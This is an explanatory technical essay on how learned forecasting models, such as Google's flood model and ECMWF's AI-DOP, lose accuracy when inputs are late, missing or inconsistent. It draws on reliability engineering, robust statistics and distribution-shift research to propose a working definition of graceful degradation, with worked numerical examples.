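# Graceful degradation in learned forecasting models: defining and measuring how accuracy falls when inputs are delayed, missing or inconsistent

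## Background: forecasters, faulty inputs and the idea of graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually as faults build up, instead of failing all at once. By the mid-1970s, computer engineers were using the phrase "graceful degradation" for machines that kept working with some of their parts broken. In a learned forecasting model, the relevant faults are in the input data, and degradation is the accuracy the model loses when readings arrive late, are missing or contradict one another. Developers usually measure accuracy on archived data with few of these defects, so the published score can be a poor guide to the model's accuracy in use.

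### What a forecaster takes in and puts out

A forecaster is a model that predicts future values from the observations available now. Training sets a learned forecaster's parameters by fitting them to past examples, each pairing a set of observations with the outcome that followed. For example, a model can be fitted to past records of rainfall and river flow without anyone specifying how rain becomes flow. If an input later takes a form that was absent from the training examples, the model will often still return a prediction, but training has not constrained what that prediction will be.

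Google's flood model is a convenient example because its developers have documented it closely. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, describe the current version, which predicts the average daily flow of a river from the present day to seven days ahead. It takes in 92 fixed facts about the land upstream, such as elevation and soil type, and daily weather series from four providers:

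- HRES, a conventional weather forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF)
- GraphCast, a learned weather forecast from Google DeepMind
- CPC, a rainfall analysis that the US agency NOAA builds from rain gauges
- IMERG, NASA's satellite estimate of rainfall

The model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. For each forecast, it processes the previous 365 days of weather one day at a time, carrying a running summary forward. Only HRES and GraphCast extend into the coming week, since the rainfall estimates from CPC and IMERG stop at the present. A forecaster that lost both HRES and GraphCast would therefore have no information about the weather to come.

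For each place and day, the model outputs a probability distribution over possible flows. When Cohen and colleagues need a single number, they use the distribution's mean.

### Why live data differ from test data

An archive includes data and corrections that arrive too late for a live forecast to use. NASA releases an early run of IMERG within hours and a more carefully calibrated final version months later. Google's model uses the early run. A developer who trained and tested a model on the final version would be measuring its accuracy on data that no live system could have at forecast time.

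ECMWF is moving AI-DOP, a forecasting model, from archived data to a live feed. AI-DOP predicts the weather directly from instrument readings, without first merging them into one estimate of the state of the atmosphere as conventional systems do. Its developers evaluated it on past periods with a fixed set of observations. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the real-time prototype must handle observations as they come in, "including gaps, delays and quality issues". It starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of readings, and the software that feeds it runs every ten minutes, so the readings it receives depend on the minute it starts.

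The archive used for training is sometimes poorer than the live data. Google's river records go back to 1980, but HRES forecasts are available for training only from about 2012 and GraphCast forecasts from about 2016. For the earlier years, Cohen and colleagues use ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past weather, and assume that its statistics resemble those of the forecasts it replaces. This assumption is reasonable, because HRES shares its physical model with ERA5-Land and GraphCast was trained on a closely related reconstruction, but much of the training input is still a substitute for what the live model receives.

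Developers can also leave a live input out of the model. Today's river flow is an obvious input for predicting tomorrow's, but the earlier Google model did not use it. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons: real-time river readings do not exist everywhere, and the system used for comparison does not use them either. Without the input, the model cannot be affected by its failure, but it also loses whatever accuracy the input would have added.

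### Late, missing and inconsistent inputs

An input fault is a delay, gap or inconsistency in what the forecaster receives, while the process that it forecasts goes on as before.

Delay is the most common of these. Google's flood model needs four data deliveries, and Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) note in *How to deal w___ missing input data* that any provider may fail to deliver in time for the next prediction. The weather company Tomorrow.io described such a delay in an incident report, *Satellite Data Degradation Affecting Real-Time Precipitation* (2026). A fault hit part of its satellite data at about 05:05 UTC on 16 July 2026, affecting places without weather radar in parts of eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. By 10:13 the data were updating again, but the company warned that real-time rainfall data might stay degraded until everything was current. It closed the incident at 13:54.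 For most of those nine hours, a flood forecaster relying on that feed would probably have had stale rainfall data for the affected places, or none.

Data that never arrive leave a gap, which can affect forecasts for much longer than the outage lasted. Gauch and colleagues note that the flood model looks back over 365 days, so one missed day stays in its input for the next year of forecasts. Software commonly marks a missing value as "not a number", and any sum that includes such a value is also "not a number". A model that cannot handle gaps would therefore produce no forecast for a year after losing one day of one weather product, which is less than 0.1% of the daily deliveries in its window. Google's current model handles gaps by combining whichever weather products are present (Cohen, 2024, *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*).

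Inconsistent inputs are harder to notice than delayed or missing ones, because every value arrives on time. *Aircraft data and COVID-19* (Ingleby, 2021) describes wind reports from some Boeing 787s in which the north–south component had the wrong sign for winds from certain directions, so a northward component of 20 metres per second would appear as a southward one. The wind speed is still correct, so a check for implausible speeds would not detect the error. It can be found only by comparing the report with those from other aircraft or with a model's own estimate. In 2018 ECMWF rejected winds from more than 550 aircraft identifiers, which also discarded good data. In 2020 it began simply correcting the sign instead, a solution Ingleby calls imperfect.

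That case involved ECMWF's physics-based system, not a learned forecaster, but AI-DOP takes in aircraft reports too. The error's effect also depended on where it occurred. About 90% of the bad winds were over the North Atlantic, where they had little impact because there were plenty of good reports. They did more harm in the South Pacific, which has fewer flights.

These faults overlap in practice. ECMWF reported in 2025 that GPS interference over parts of eastern Europe and the Middle East had left gaps in its aircraft wind data and had also caused occasional bad values that its checks missed. Operators also turn one fault into another on purpose. When a channel of the satellite instrument AIRS became noisy in June 2025, ECMWF blocked the instrument until 10 July because it preferred missing data to doubtful readings.

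### Error measures and reference forecasts

To speak of lost accuracy one needs a measure of error. The commonest for single-number forecasts is the mean squared error. With n forecasts ŷ and outcomes y, it is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

Squaring makes large misses dominate: one miss of 10 units costs as much as a hundred misses of 1 unit.

For forecasts that are whole distributions, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(z) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, and let S(z) be a step that is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there upward. Then

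CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − S(z))² dz

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the gap between the cumulative probabilities of the forecast and of a perfect forecast, which puts all its probability on the value that occurs. It squares that gap and adds it up over all possible values, so lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives even odds to flows of 80 and 120 cubic metres per second, and the flow turns out to be 120. Between those two values, the forecast's cumulative probability is ½ and the perfect forecast's is 0, so the CRPS is 40 × (½)² = 10. A forecast of exactly 100, the mean of that distribution, would have scored 20, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

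When failed inputs leave a forecaster with half its usual information, it should give a wider distribution. The squared error of the mean does not measure whether it does, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises distributions that are too narrow or too wide.

An error figure means little without a comparison, and forecasters of every kind use the same few simple references. In the table, y(t) is the value at the present time t, h is the number of steps ahead, m is the length of the season (seven for a weekly pattern in daily data) and d is a delay in the readings.

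| Reference forecast | Prediction for h steps ahead | Effect of a delay of d steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | y(t) | Must use the older value y(t − d) |
| Seasonal repeat, for h up to m | y(t + h − m) | None while d is at most m − h |
| Long-run average | Mean of the past record | Practically none |

The effect of a delay on the last-value forecast is simple enough to work out by hand. If a series has a steady variance σ² and a correlation ρ(k) between values k steps apart, a last-value forecast made h steps ahead with data d steps late has a mean squared error of 2σ²(1 − ρ(h + d)). The long-run average has an error of about σ² however late the data are, so the last value is the better forecast only while ρ(h + d) exceeds ½. If the correlation falls by a tenth each day (0.9, 0.81 and so on), the error of a one-day-ahead forecast from the last value is 0.2σ² with fresh data, 0.94σ² with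 data five days late and 1.04σ² with data six days late, at which point the average is more accurate.

Hydrologists' standard score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, includes one such comparison. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to the variance of the observations, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model no better than the observed average scores 0. At river gauges that contributed training data, Cohen and colleagues report a median score of 0.83 for the present day and 0.64 at seven days ahead. In the median basin, the model's mean squared error is therefore 17% of the error from predicting the average for the present day, and 36% at seven days ahead. The comparison gives the average a slight advantage because it uses the mean of the test period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

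### Where the phrase comes from

According to Parhami's *From Defects to Failures*, the term "fault-tolerant computing" dates from the mid-1960s, and early work emphasized self-repair and masking. Masking means hiding a fault so completely that the user sees no change. The standard method is to run several copies of a unit on the same task and take a majority vote. This requires a lot of extra hardware, since most of the copies duplicate work that one unit could do.

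Gracefully degrading machines use every working unit and carry on with fewer when one fails. The term was in use by the time *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) analysed how such machines crash (standby sparing means keeping idle units ready as replacements). The paper identified four causes, including resource exhaustion and solitary faults. As the names suggest, a machine may lose units until too few remain, or a single fault may crash it while most of its parts still work, so a design that degrades gracefully under one fault can still fail abruptly under another.

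The Pluribus multiprocessor shows the commercial appeal of graceful degradation. Its software removed failing modules and brought in spares where it had them. Katsuki, Elsam and colleagues present this in *Pluribus* as a considerable saving for users who want the machine available as much as possible and can tolerate some faults.

In a machine with three processors, the effect of a failure depends on how the processors are arranged. If all three do the same job and vote on the result, the machine does the work of one processor, and a single failure doesn't change its output. If they share the work, the machine does three times as much, and a single failure reduces its output by a third. If each processor depends on the output of the one before, the first failure stops the whole machine, and engineers call such a design brittle.

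The idea needs some adjustment for forecasting, because a computer that has lost a processor typically gives the same answers more slowly, whereas a forecaster that has lost an input gives different answers, on time and in the usual format. Masking is possible only where the remaining inputs carry the same information as the lost one, as over the North Atlantic. Elsewhere some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, and a designer can only keep it small. Parhami also warns that "fault tolerance" means nothing until someone specifies which faults the system should tolerate. The same applies to forecasters, since one that copes well with a missing rainfall product may do badly when the product is present but wrong.

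### Input faults and changes in the process

Machine-learning researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. The term covers input faults, but it also covers changes in the system being forecast. A new dam, for example, changes how a river responds to rain even when every gauge works perfectly, so the forecaster has to learn a new relation between conditions and outcome. When the inputs are faulty, the old relation still holds, but the forecaster has worse information about the conditions.

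Whether a change in the data is an input fault or a change in the underlying process depends on what the model is forecasting. Ingleby reports that the number of aircraft weather reports worldwide fell by 75% between mid-March and mid-April 2020. For a weather forecaster this was an input fault, because the laws governing the atmosphere had not changed. For someone forecasting air traffic, the missing reports would have been evidence that the process had changed. Electricity demand also changed in those weeks because people stayed at home, so demand forecasters faced a change in the process even if their meters worked properly.

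A forecaster receives only the readings, and a real change and a faulty sensor can produce the same ones. For example, a valley's rainfall series might drop to zero for three weeks because of a drought or because the rain gauge has failed. In a drought, the right forecast is a falling river. If the gauge has failed, the forecast should be based on other sources. Without other sources, a model cannot learn to tell the two cases apart, however much it is trained. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then an average of the two answers, weighted by the probability of each cause given the readings, and it will be wrong to some degree in both cases.

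ECMWF compares each reading with its own short-range forecast for that time and place. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference a background departure. A large departure could mean a bad instrument or a bad forecast. Statistics by instrument and by area help to identify the cause, as do comparisons with other weather centres, which show whether an anomaly is local to ECMWF's processing or affects everyone.

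A tester can more easily take an archived period, damage the inputs and leave the outcomes alone, so that the process is unchanged by construction. ECMWF had done this with its physics-based system for three months of 2019, rerunning the forecasts without any aircraft data. Errors 12 hours ahead rose by up to almost 10% for temperature and 13% for wind, with the largest effect near cruising altitude in the northern hemisphere. When most aircraft reports disappeared the next year, forecast scores showed no clear drop. Ingleby points out that more than a quarter of the aircraft data remained, that new satellite data arrived in the same months, and that skill varies from year to year. There was also no parallel run with normal aircraft data for comparison, and he is sure that such a run would have done better.

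## Stating the property so that it can be tested

ECMWF's trial with the 2019 aircraft data had a single level of damage, the loss of every report. A test for graceful degradation needs a series of levels and a rule for judging the results. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, a benchmark for forecasters, supply a convenient notation. They write a fault as an operator T that turns a clean input history X into a damaged one. Its settings Θ include when the fault starts, how long it lasts and which channels it affects. The operator never changes the outcome Y, so the benchmark always scores a forecaster f against what really happened. With an error measure ℓ, such as squared error, the expected error under a given fault is

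E(Θ) = average of ℓ( f(T_Θ(X)), Y )

If a single number s, the severity, represents all the settings, then E is a function of s and its graph is the degradation curve. E(0) is the clean error, E(s) for s > 0 is the fault-time error, and E(s)/E(0) is the degradation ratio.

Severity seldom describes a fault completely. If 30% of values are missing, the gaps may be scattered through the record or form one block at its end, and a forecaster may handle scattered gaps but fail on the block. Zhao and colleagues therefore define both an average error over all the settings in a family of faults and a worst error for any one setting. The average depends on how often the tester draws each setting, while a single rare setting can determine the worst error. Anyone publishing a degradation curve needs to say whether it shows the average or the worst error.

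Deciding whether the curve shows graceful degradation requires a criterion. Researchers in reliability engineering, robust statistics and distribution shift have all proposed criteria, mostly for systems other than forecasters.

### Levels of service, kinds of failure and recovery

Meyer (1980), in *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems*, introduced performability for computers that can lose performance without failing outright. The first application was to aircraft control computers under development for NASA, which could drop their least critical tasks after losing hardware. Let Y be what a system accomplishes over a period of use, such as the share of tasks it completes. For any set B of accomplishment levels,

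Perf(B) = P(Y ∈ B)

If B is "at least 95% of tasks", Perf(B) is the probability that the system completes at least 95% of them.

Meyer's retrospective *Performability* (1992) uses a telephone network as its motivating case. Engineers had two standard measures for such a network. Performance was the share of calls it connected when its equipment had no faults. Reliability was the probability that this share never fell below a failure threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a fault lowers the share from 99% to 92%. The performance measure excludes this case because the equipment is faulty, and the reliability measure counts it as a complete success. Forecasting has the same gap. A benchmark score on clean data measures accuracy only with complete inputs, and an uptime figure counts every forecast issued, so neither shows when a forecast issued on time is bad because its data were stale.

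Performability takes in the whole distribution of Y, which matters because averages conceal bad periods. Two forecasters can have the same average accuracy over a year although one is slightly worse every day and the other is useless for a fortnight. For a computer with several processors, Meyer, in *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability*, writes

Y = Σ r(i) W(i) / t

where W(i) is the time the machine spends with i working processors during a period t, and r(i) is the share of arriving tasks that it completes in that state. A forecaster's states would be the combinations of inputs available to it, with an accuracy for each.

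Performability has two drawbacks as a definition of graceful degradation. It depends on how often faults occur, so a forecaster's performability improves when its data supplier becomes more reliable, even if the forecaster is unchanged. It also does not separate gradual loss from sudden loss, because it applies equally well to a system that works perfectly until it fails completely. It is still a good measure for deciding whether to put a system into service.

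In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) express a program's requirements as a family of specifications, each tied to a set of constraints on the program's environment. While the strongest set holds, the program must meet its preferred specification. When only a weaker set holds, a looser specification applies, which permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". In one of their examples, a program tries to read a value too soon after another program wrote it, a timing anomaly similar to the problem of late data.

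The family forms what mathematicians call a lattice, because some sets of constraints are neither stronger nor weaker than others. In Google's flood model, losing the CPC rainfall analysis is neither a stronger nor a weaker fault than losing the IMERG satellite estimate, but losing both is worse than losing either. With four weather products there are 16 combinations of present and absent, and an operator following Herlihy and Wing would set an error limit for each. The limit could loosen as products drop out but never tighten. This makes the operator decide in advance what error is acceptable, but it doesn't restrict how far the limit can loosen with each loss. An operator could require high accuracy with four products and nothing with three, and a model whose forecasts became useless after losing one product would still comply.

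*Fault-Tolerant Wait-Free Shared Objects* (Jayanti, Chandra and Toueg, 1992) sets a different requirement, which concerns the kind of failure. It studies data structures that several processes use at once, and calls a design gracefully degrading if the whole never fails more severely than its parts, even when every part fails. The mildest failure in its ranking is a crash after which the object answers every request with an explicit error. Next is omission, where some requests get an error and others get a correct answer. The most severe is arbitrary failure, where the object may return wrong answers that look correct.

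The guarantee can require more parts. To survive three omission failures, one basic type of object needs four parts without graceful degradation and seven with it. Jayanti and colleagues prove that a large class of objects cannot have the guarantee for crashes. When one part crashes, the object tends to fail the requests that reach that part and answer the rest, which is an omission failure rather than a crash.

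By this ranking, a missing reading is a mild fault, because software can detect that the value is absent. A model that fills the gap with a guess and then issues a confident wrong forecast turns it into the worst kind of failure. It would be better for the model to widen its stated range, so that the user can at least see that something is wrong. Any definition of graceful degradation should therefore include how well stated uncertainty matches actual error, as well as the size of the error.

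Recovery is the concern of earthquake engineers. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plot the quality of a community's infrastructure over time as a percentage Q(t). An earthquake at time t₀ pushes Q down, and repairs bring it back to 100 at time t₁. They measure the loss of resilience by the area between the curve and the 100% line:

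R = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

The area combines the depth of the loss with its duration, so different losses can have the same area. A loss of 50 points for two days and a loss of 10 points for ten days both come to 100 point-days, but only the first would affect a user who can tolerate a 20-point loss. Reporting depth and duration as well is safer.

A fault's effects can outlast the fault, as with the one-day gap that stays in the flood model's input for a year. Meyer mentions a similar result for service queues, where a backlog builds up during a breakdown and congestion can persist long after the repair. A degradation curve has severity on its horizontal axis, so it cannot show how long the effects last. Showing that requires a second curve, with time on the horizontal axis, that continues past the end of the fault.

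### How estimates worsen as data worsen

Statisticians have worked out exactly how some simple estimates respond to bad data. In the standard setting, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the expected distribution F, and the remaining share ε comes from any distribution H whatever:

G = (1 − ε)F + εH

If the true centre is 0, the mean of G is ε times the mean of H. Loh (2023) concludes in *Robust statistics* that the sample mean "could be arbitrarily biased", because H can lie any distance from 0. For example, a single reading with a misplaced decimal point can noticeably shift the average of a thousand readings.

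The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination at one point x. For an estimate T, with Δₓ standing for a distribution that puts all its probability on x,

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F) ] / ε

For the mean, the influence function at x is x minus the true mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from it. For the median of normal data, it is plus or minus 1.25 standard deviations, however far x is from the median. Contaminating 1% of the data therefore moves the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations. Since the influence function is a slope at zero contamination, it gives little information about heavy faults.

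Croux and Haesbroeck's *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges* uses the maximum-bias curve B(ε), which gives the largest error that contaminating a share ε of the data can cause. The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which B(ε) becomes infinite.

The median's curve takes only a few lines to derive. The worst contamination puts all the bad data far out on one side, say the right. Half of all the data must still lie below the median m, and everything there is good data, so (1 − ε)F(m) = ½. Solving for m gives

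B(ε) = F⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) )

For normal data, the worst bias is 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination, 0.43 at 25%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%. At 50% it is unbounded. Extrapolating linearly from the slope given by the influence function would give 0.61 at 49%, less than a third of the true figure.

Two other estimates are useful for comparison. The 25% trimmed mean is the average of the data that remain after removing the lowest and highest quarters. The 25% midrange is the point halfway between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Croux and Haesbroeck's formulas give the following worst biases for normal data, in standard deviations.

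| Share of bad data | Mean | Median | 25% trimmed mean | 25% midrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No bound | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 20% | No bound | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 24% | No bound | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 25% | No bound | 0.43 | 0.55 | No bound |
| 40% | No bound | 0.97 | No bound | No bound |
| 49% | No bound | 2.06 | No bound | No bound |
| 50% | No bound | No bound | No bound | No bound |

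A claim of graceful degradation has to state the range of severities it covers, because a smooth error curve inside that range is no evidence about severities outside it. For example, the trimmed mean and the midrange both have a breakdown point of 25%. The midrange's error climbs steeply before that point, so tests at 20% and 24% would show the breakdown approaching. The trimmed mean's worst error is only about half a standard deviation at 25%, but it has no bound just above that. Someone who stopped testing at 25% would see a gentle curve and no sign of the breakdown.

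Adrover and Ruiz (2025) also argue, in *On the relationship between concentration inequalities and maximum bias for depth estimators*, that the breakdown point is only one aspect of the maximum-bias curve. They think statisticians usually neglect the full curve because it is hard to derive. Testers can measure a forecasting model's degradation curve by experiment, so they have less excuse for reporting a single point.

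A moderate fault can do more harm than an extreme one. Croux and Haesbroeck analyse an estimate that finds the shortest interval containing a given share of the data, such as half, and takes its midpoint. Bad values far from the rest of the data have no effect on this estimate, but moderately displaced values can pull it well off centre. The aircraft winds with the wrong sign but plausible speeds were a practical example. Testing only the most severe faults could therefore miss the most harmful ones.

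No estimate in this setting has a lower maximum-bias curve than the median. But on clean normal data the median's efficiency is 64%, so it needs about 1.6 times as many readings as the mean for the same precision. The 25% trimmed mean has an efficiency of 84%. Croux and Haesbroeck point out that anyone who looked only at the worst bias would always choose the median. They favour the trimmed mean, whose curve is nearly as low for contamination up to 25%.

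These ideas must be adapted to forecasting. A model that never predicts a flow above the largest in its training data has a finite error whatever inputs it receives, so by the statisticians' definition it never breaks down. A more useful limit is the error of a fallback forecast, a simple prediction that needs few or no live inputs, such as the long-run average. The breakdown severity is the lowest severity at which the forecaster does worse than the fallback. For the last-value forecast in the earlier example, this was a delay of six days.

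Forecasters also need a lower limit on error, like the one the median's curve provides. This limit is the achievable error, the lowest error any forecaster could reach with the inputs that remain. Developers can estimate it by retraining a model on those inputs. Subtracting the achievable error from the error during a fault leaves the excess loss, which is the part due to the model.

### Measures from the study of distribution shift

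Researchers who test image classifiers have faced a similar problem in separating robustness from general accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged test images in 15 ways, including blur and noise, at five severities each. For each kind of damage, their relative corruption error compares the rise in a classifier's error with the rise for AlexNet, an older network:

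relative corruption error = Σ (E(s) − E(0)) / Σ (E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0))

Both sums run over the five severities. Newer networks made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on both clean and damaged images. But the amount by which error rose from clean to damaged images barely changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead ask how a model does compared with others of similar accuracy. They fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the standard test, using ordinary models. A model's effective robustness is its surplus over that prediction:

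effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

In an evaluation of 204 models, robustness to artificial damage often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts, such as a newly collected set of photographs. To apply the measure to a forecaster, one would replace accuracies with errors and reverse the sign.

The measure depends heavily on the baseline. Shi, Carlini and colleagues objected in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that a single standard test is a poor baseline for models trained on different data. Controlling for accuracy on several tests shrank the large advantage of CLIP and similar models, which learn from images paired with text. The same objection applies to any comparison between a forecaster pretrained on thousands of series and one fitted to a single site.

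In forecasting, even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that models with better accuracy on clean data tended to be less robust. If β predicted worse performance on degraded inputs for models that are more accurate on clean data, an accurate model could earn a positive score by failing less badly than other accurate models. Effective robustness also can't reveal a weakness that all the models share, because that weakness becomes part of the baseline. Excess loss avoids this problem in principle, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of achievable error.

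Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, reverse the question. They fix a limit y on the average loss and look for the smallest shift that pushes performance past it:

I(y) = min over Q of { D(Q‖P) : average loss under Q ≥ y }

P is the usual distribution of cases, Q is a shifted one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. If losses under P are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, then I(y) = (y − μ)² / (2τ²). A limit y two standard deviations above the mean loss μ gives a stability of 2, and a limit three above gives 4.5.

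This sensibly starts from the user's tolerance, but the divergence is an awkward measure for input faults because it only allows Q to make existing kinds of case more or less common. If the record contains no frozen sensors, a single one counts as an infinitely large shift. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, deal with this by letting the values in the data change as well as their frequencies. Breakdown severity measures the same kind of thing in plainer units, such as hours of delay, with the fallback's error as the limit. It is less general because it covers only the kind of fault that the tester has chosen.

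### A working definition

No single one of these definitions covers everything a user would want from a forecaster with faulty inputs. The working definition below is an assembly of parts from the different fields, not an established standard. Let E(s) be the fault-time error, A(s) the achievable error and B(s) the error of the fallback forecast, all at severity s. The excess loss is L(s) = E(s) − A(s). A forecaster degrades gracefully under a named kind of fault, for severities from 0 to S, if it meets four conditions:

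1. Excess loss rises by no more than a set amount δ over each step Δ in severity: L(s + Δ) − L(s) ≤ δ.
2. Error stays below the fallback's: E(s) < B(s).
3. Stated uncertainty matches actual error at each severity. For example, about 90% of outcomes fall inside the forecaster's 90% ranges.
4. Once the inputs return to normal, error comes back to within a set margin of the clean error in a set time.

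The tester has to set the range, step and tolerances before running the test, because setting them afterwards would let almost any curve pass.

The first condition uses excess loss because a jump in error is sometimes unavoidable. For example, if Google's flood model lost both HRES and GraphCast, any other model with the remaining inputs would also do much worse, so a steep rise in error would not by itself count against Google's model. An abrupt failure, in which error rises far more over a small step than achievable error does, breaches this condition.

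The step size also matters. When a tester halves the step, a gradual rise per step roughly halves, but a sudden jump stays the same size. Smaller steps, with δ reduced in proportion, therefore distinguish the two better. Some faults can't be divided into smaller steps. A weather product, for example, is either available or missing, so the natural step is the loss of one more product from any starting combination. With four products, there are 32 such steps to check.

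The second condition limits the total rise, because many small rises can add up to a large one. It compares the forecaster with B(s) instead of a fixed number because the fault also affects some fallbacks. The third condition applies at each severity separately, because ranges that are too wide for mild faults and too narrow for severe ones can look right on average.

A daily series can illustrate these conditions. Each day's departure from the long-run average is 0.9 times the previous day's, plus fresh noise. A model trained on timely readings learns to predict tomorrow's departure as 0.9 times today's. If readings then arrive d days late and the inputs don't indicate the delay, the model still multiplies the old departure by 0.9 when it should use a smaller factor. With ρ = 0.9^(d+1) and errors in units of the series' variance, the model's mean squared error is 1.81 − 1.8ρ, while the best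 possible forecast has an error of 1 − ρ². The fallback forecast is the long-run average.

| Delay in days | Achievable error | Model's error | Model's excess loss | Long-run average's error | Long-run average's excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.28 |
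| 6 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.19 |

Suppose the stated range is zero to six days and δ is 0.05 per day. The model meets the first two conditions because its excess loss never rises by more than about 0.04 in a day and its error stays below the fallback's until day seven. It also meets the fourth, because it uses only the latest reading and so recovers as soon as timely readings return. But it fails the third. Because it was trained on fresh data, its stated error variance is 0.19 whatever the delay. When readings are five days late, the true variance is about 4.5 times as large, so the model's forecast ranges are too narrow and would badly mislead a user who relied on them.

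### Why clean error has to be reported too

The long-run average in the same table has a flat degradation curve, with a degradation ratio of 1 at every delay, which no useful forecaster is likely to match. Its excess loss falls as the delay grows, because the best possible forecast gets worse and approaches the average's accuracy. If its stated variance is correct, its uncertainty is right too, and it has nothing to recover from. It fails only the second condition, which requires a forecaster to beat the long-run average.

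A nearly useless forecast can still pass all four conditions. For example, a forecast that moves just 1% of the way from the long-run average towards the latest reading has an error of 0.98 with fresh data and 0.99 with data a week late, so it beats the fallback throughout. The trained model's error with fresh data is 0.19. The conditions cannot exclude the weaker forecast because they concern only how accuracy changes and whether it stays above a low floor. A developer therefore has to report the clean error as well, and a user who needs a certain accuracy when the inputs are good should set a limit on it.

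The same difficulty arises when comparing serious models. Suppose a fault raises one forecaster's error from 10 to 20 and another's from 25 to 30. The second has the lower degradation ratio, 1.2 against 2, and the smaller absolute rise, but the first is more accurate with or without the fault. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) separately reports clean error, degradation in the worst fault scenario, and error during the fault in the worst scenario.

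## Finding how much loss is unavoidable

The first of the four conditions limits excess loss, so a tester needs the achievable error before judging a model. For squared error, the two quantities separate exactly. Let m be the average outcome given everything the forecaster receives, and let f be the forecast it issues. The miss, y − f, equals (y − m) + (m − f). Since y − m averages zero for any given inputs, the cross term disappears when one squares this sum and takes the average:

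average of (y − f)² = average of (y − m)² + average of (m − f)²

The average of (y − m)² is the achievable error. It depends only on the process and the remaining inputs, so no change to the model can reduce it. The average of (m − f)² is the excess loss, which a better model could bring to zero.

### A late reading

The series from the last section serves again here, with hours in place of days. Each value x is a departure from the long-run average and has a variance of 1:

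x(t + 1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t + 1)

The fresh noise w must have a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to keep the variance of x at 1. At time t the forecaster has to predict x(t + 1), but its latest reading is d hours old. Applying the rule d + 1 times gives

x(t + 1) = 0.9^(d+1) x(t − d) + [ w(t + 1) + 0.9 w(t) + … + 0.9^d w(t − d + 1) ]

The bracket contains the noise from the hours since the last reading, and nothing the forecaster has received helps to predict it. Earlier readings don't help either, because the latest one already carries their effect. The best forecast is therefore 0.9^(d+1) x(t − d), and the achievable error is the variance of the bracket:

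A(d) = 0.19 (1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81^d) = 1 − 0.9^(2(d+1))

*On the Monotonicity of Information Aging* (Shisher and Sun, 2024) gives a general formula for forecasts from a single old reading, and this formula leads to the same result.

A model that treats the late value as fresh predicts 0.9 x(t − d). Its forecast differs from the best one by (0.9 − 0.9^(d+1)) x(t − d), so its excess loss is (0.9 − 0.9^(d+1))². Adding the achievable error gives the total used in the last section, 1.81 − 1.8 × 0.9^(d+1). The table extends the earlier one to longer delays and adds the best multiplier.

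| Hours late | Best multiplier | Achievable error | Error if treated as fresh | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.35 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.68 | 0.69 |

At 12 hours, the model's error is 7.1 times its clean error. The best possible forecast's error also rises, to 4.9 times its clean value, so about 64% of the increase in the model's error is unavoidable. The remaining increase of 0.42 is due to the model. As in the daily version, the model does worse than a forecast of the long-run average once the delay reaches seven steps.

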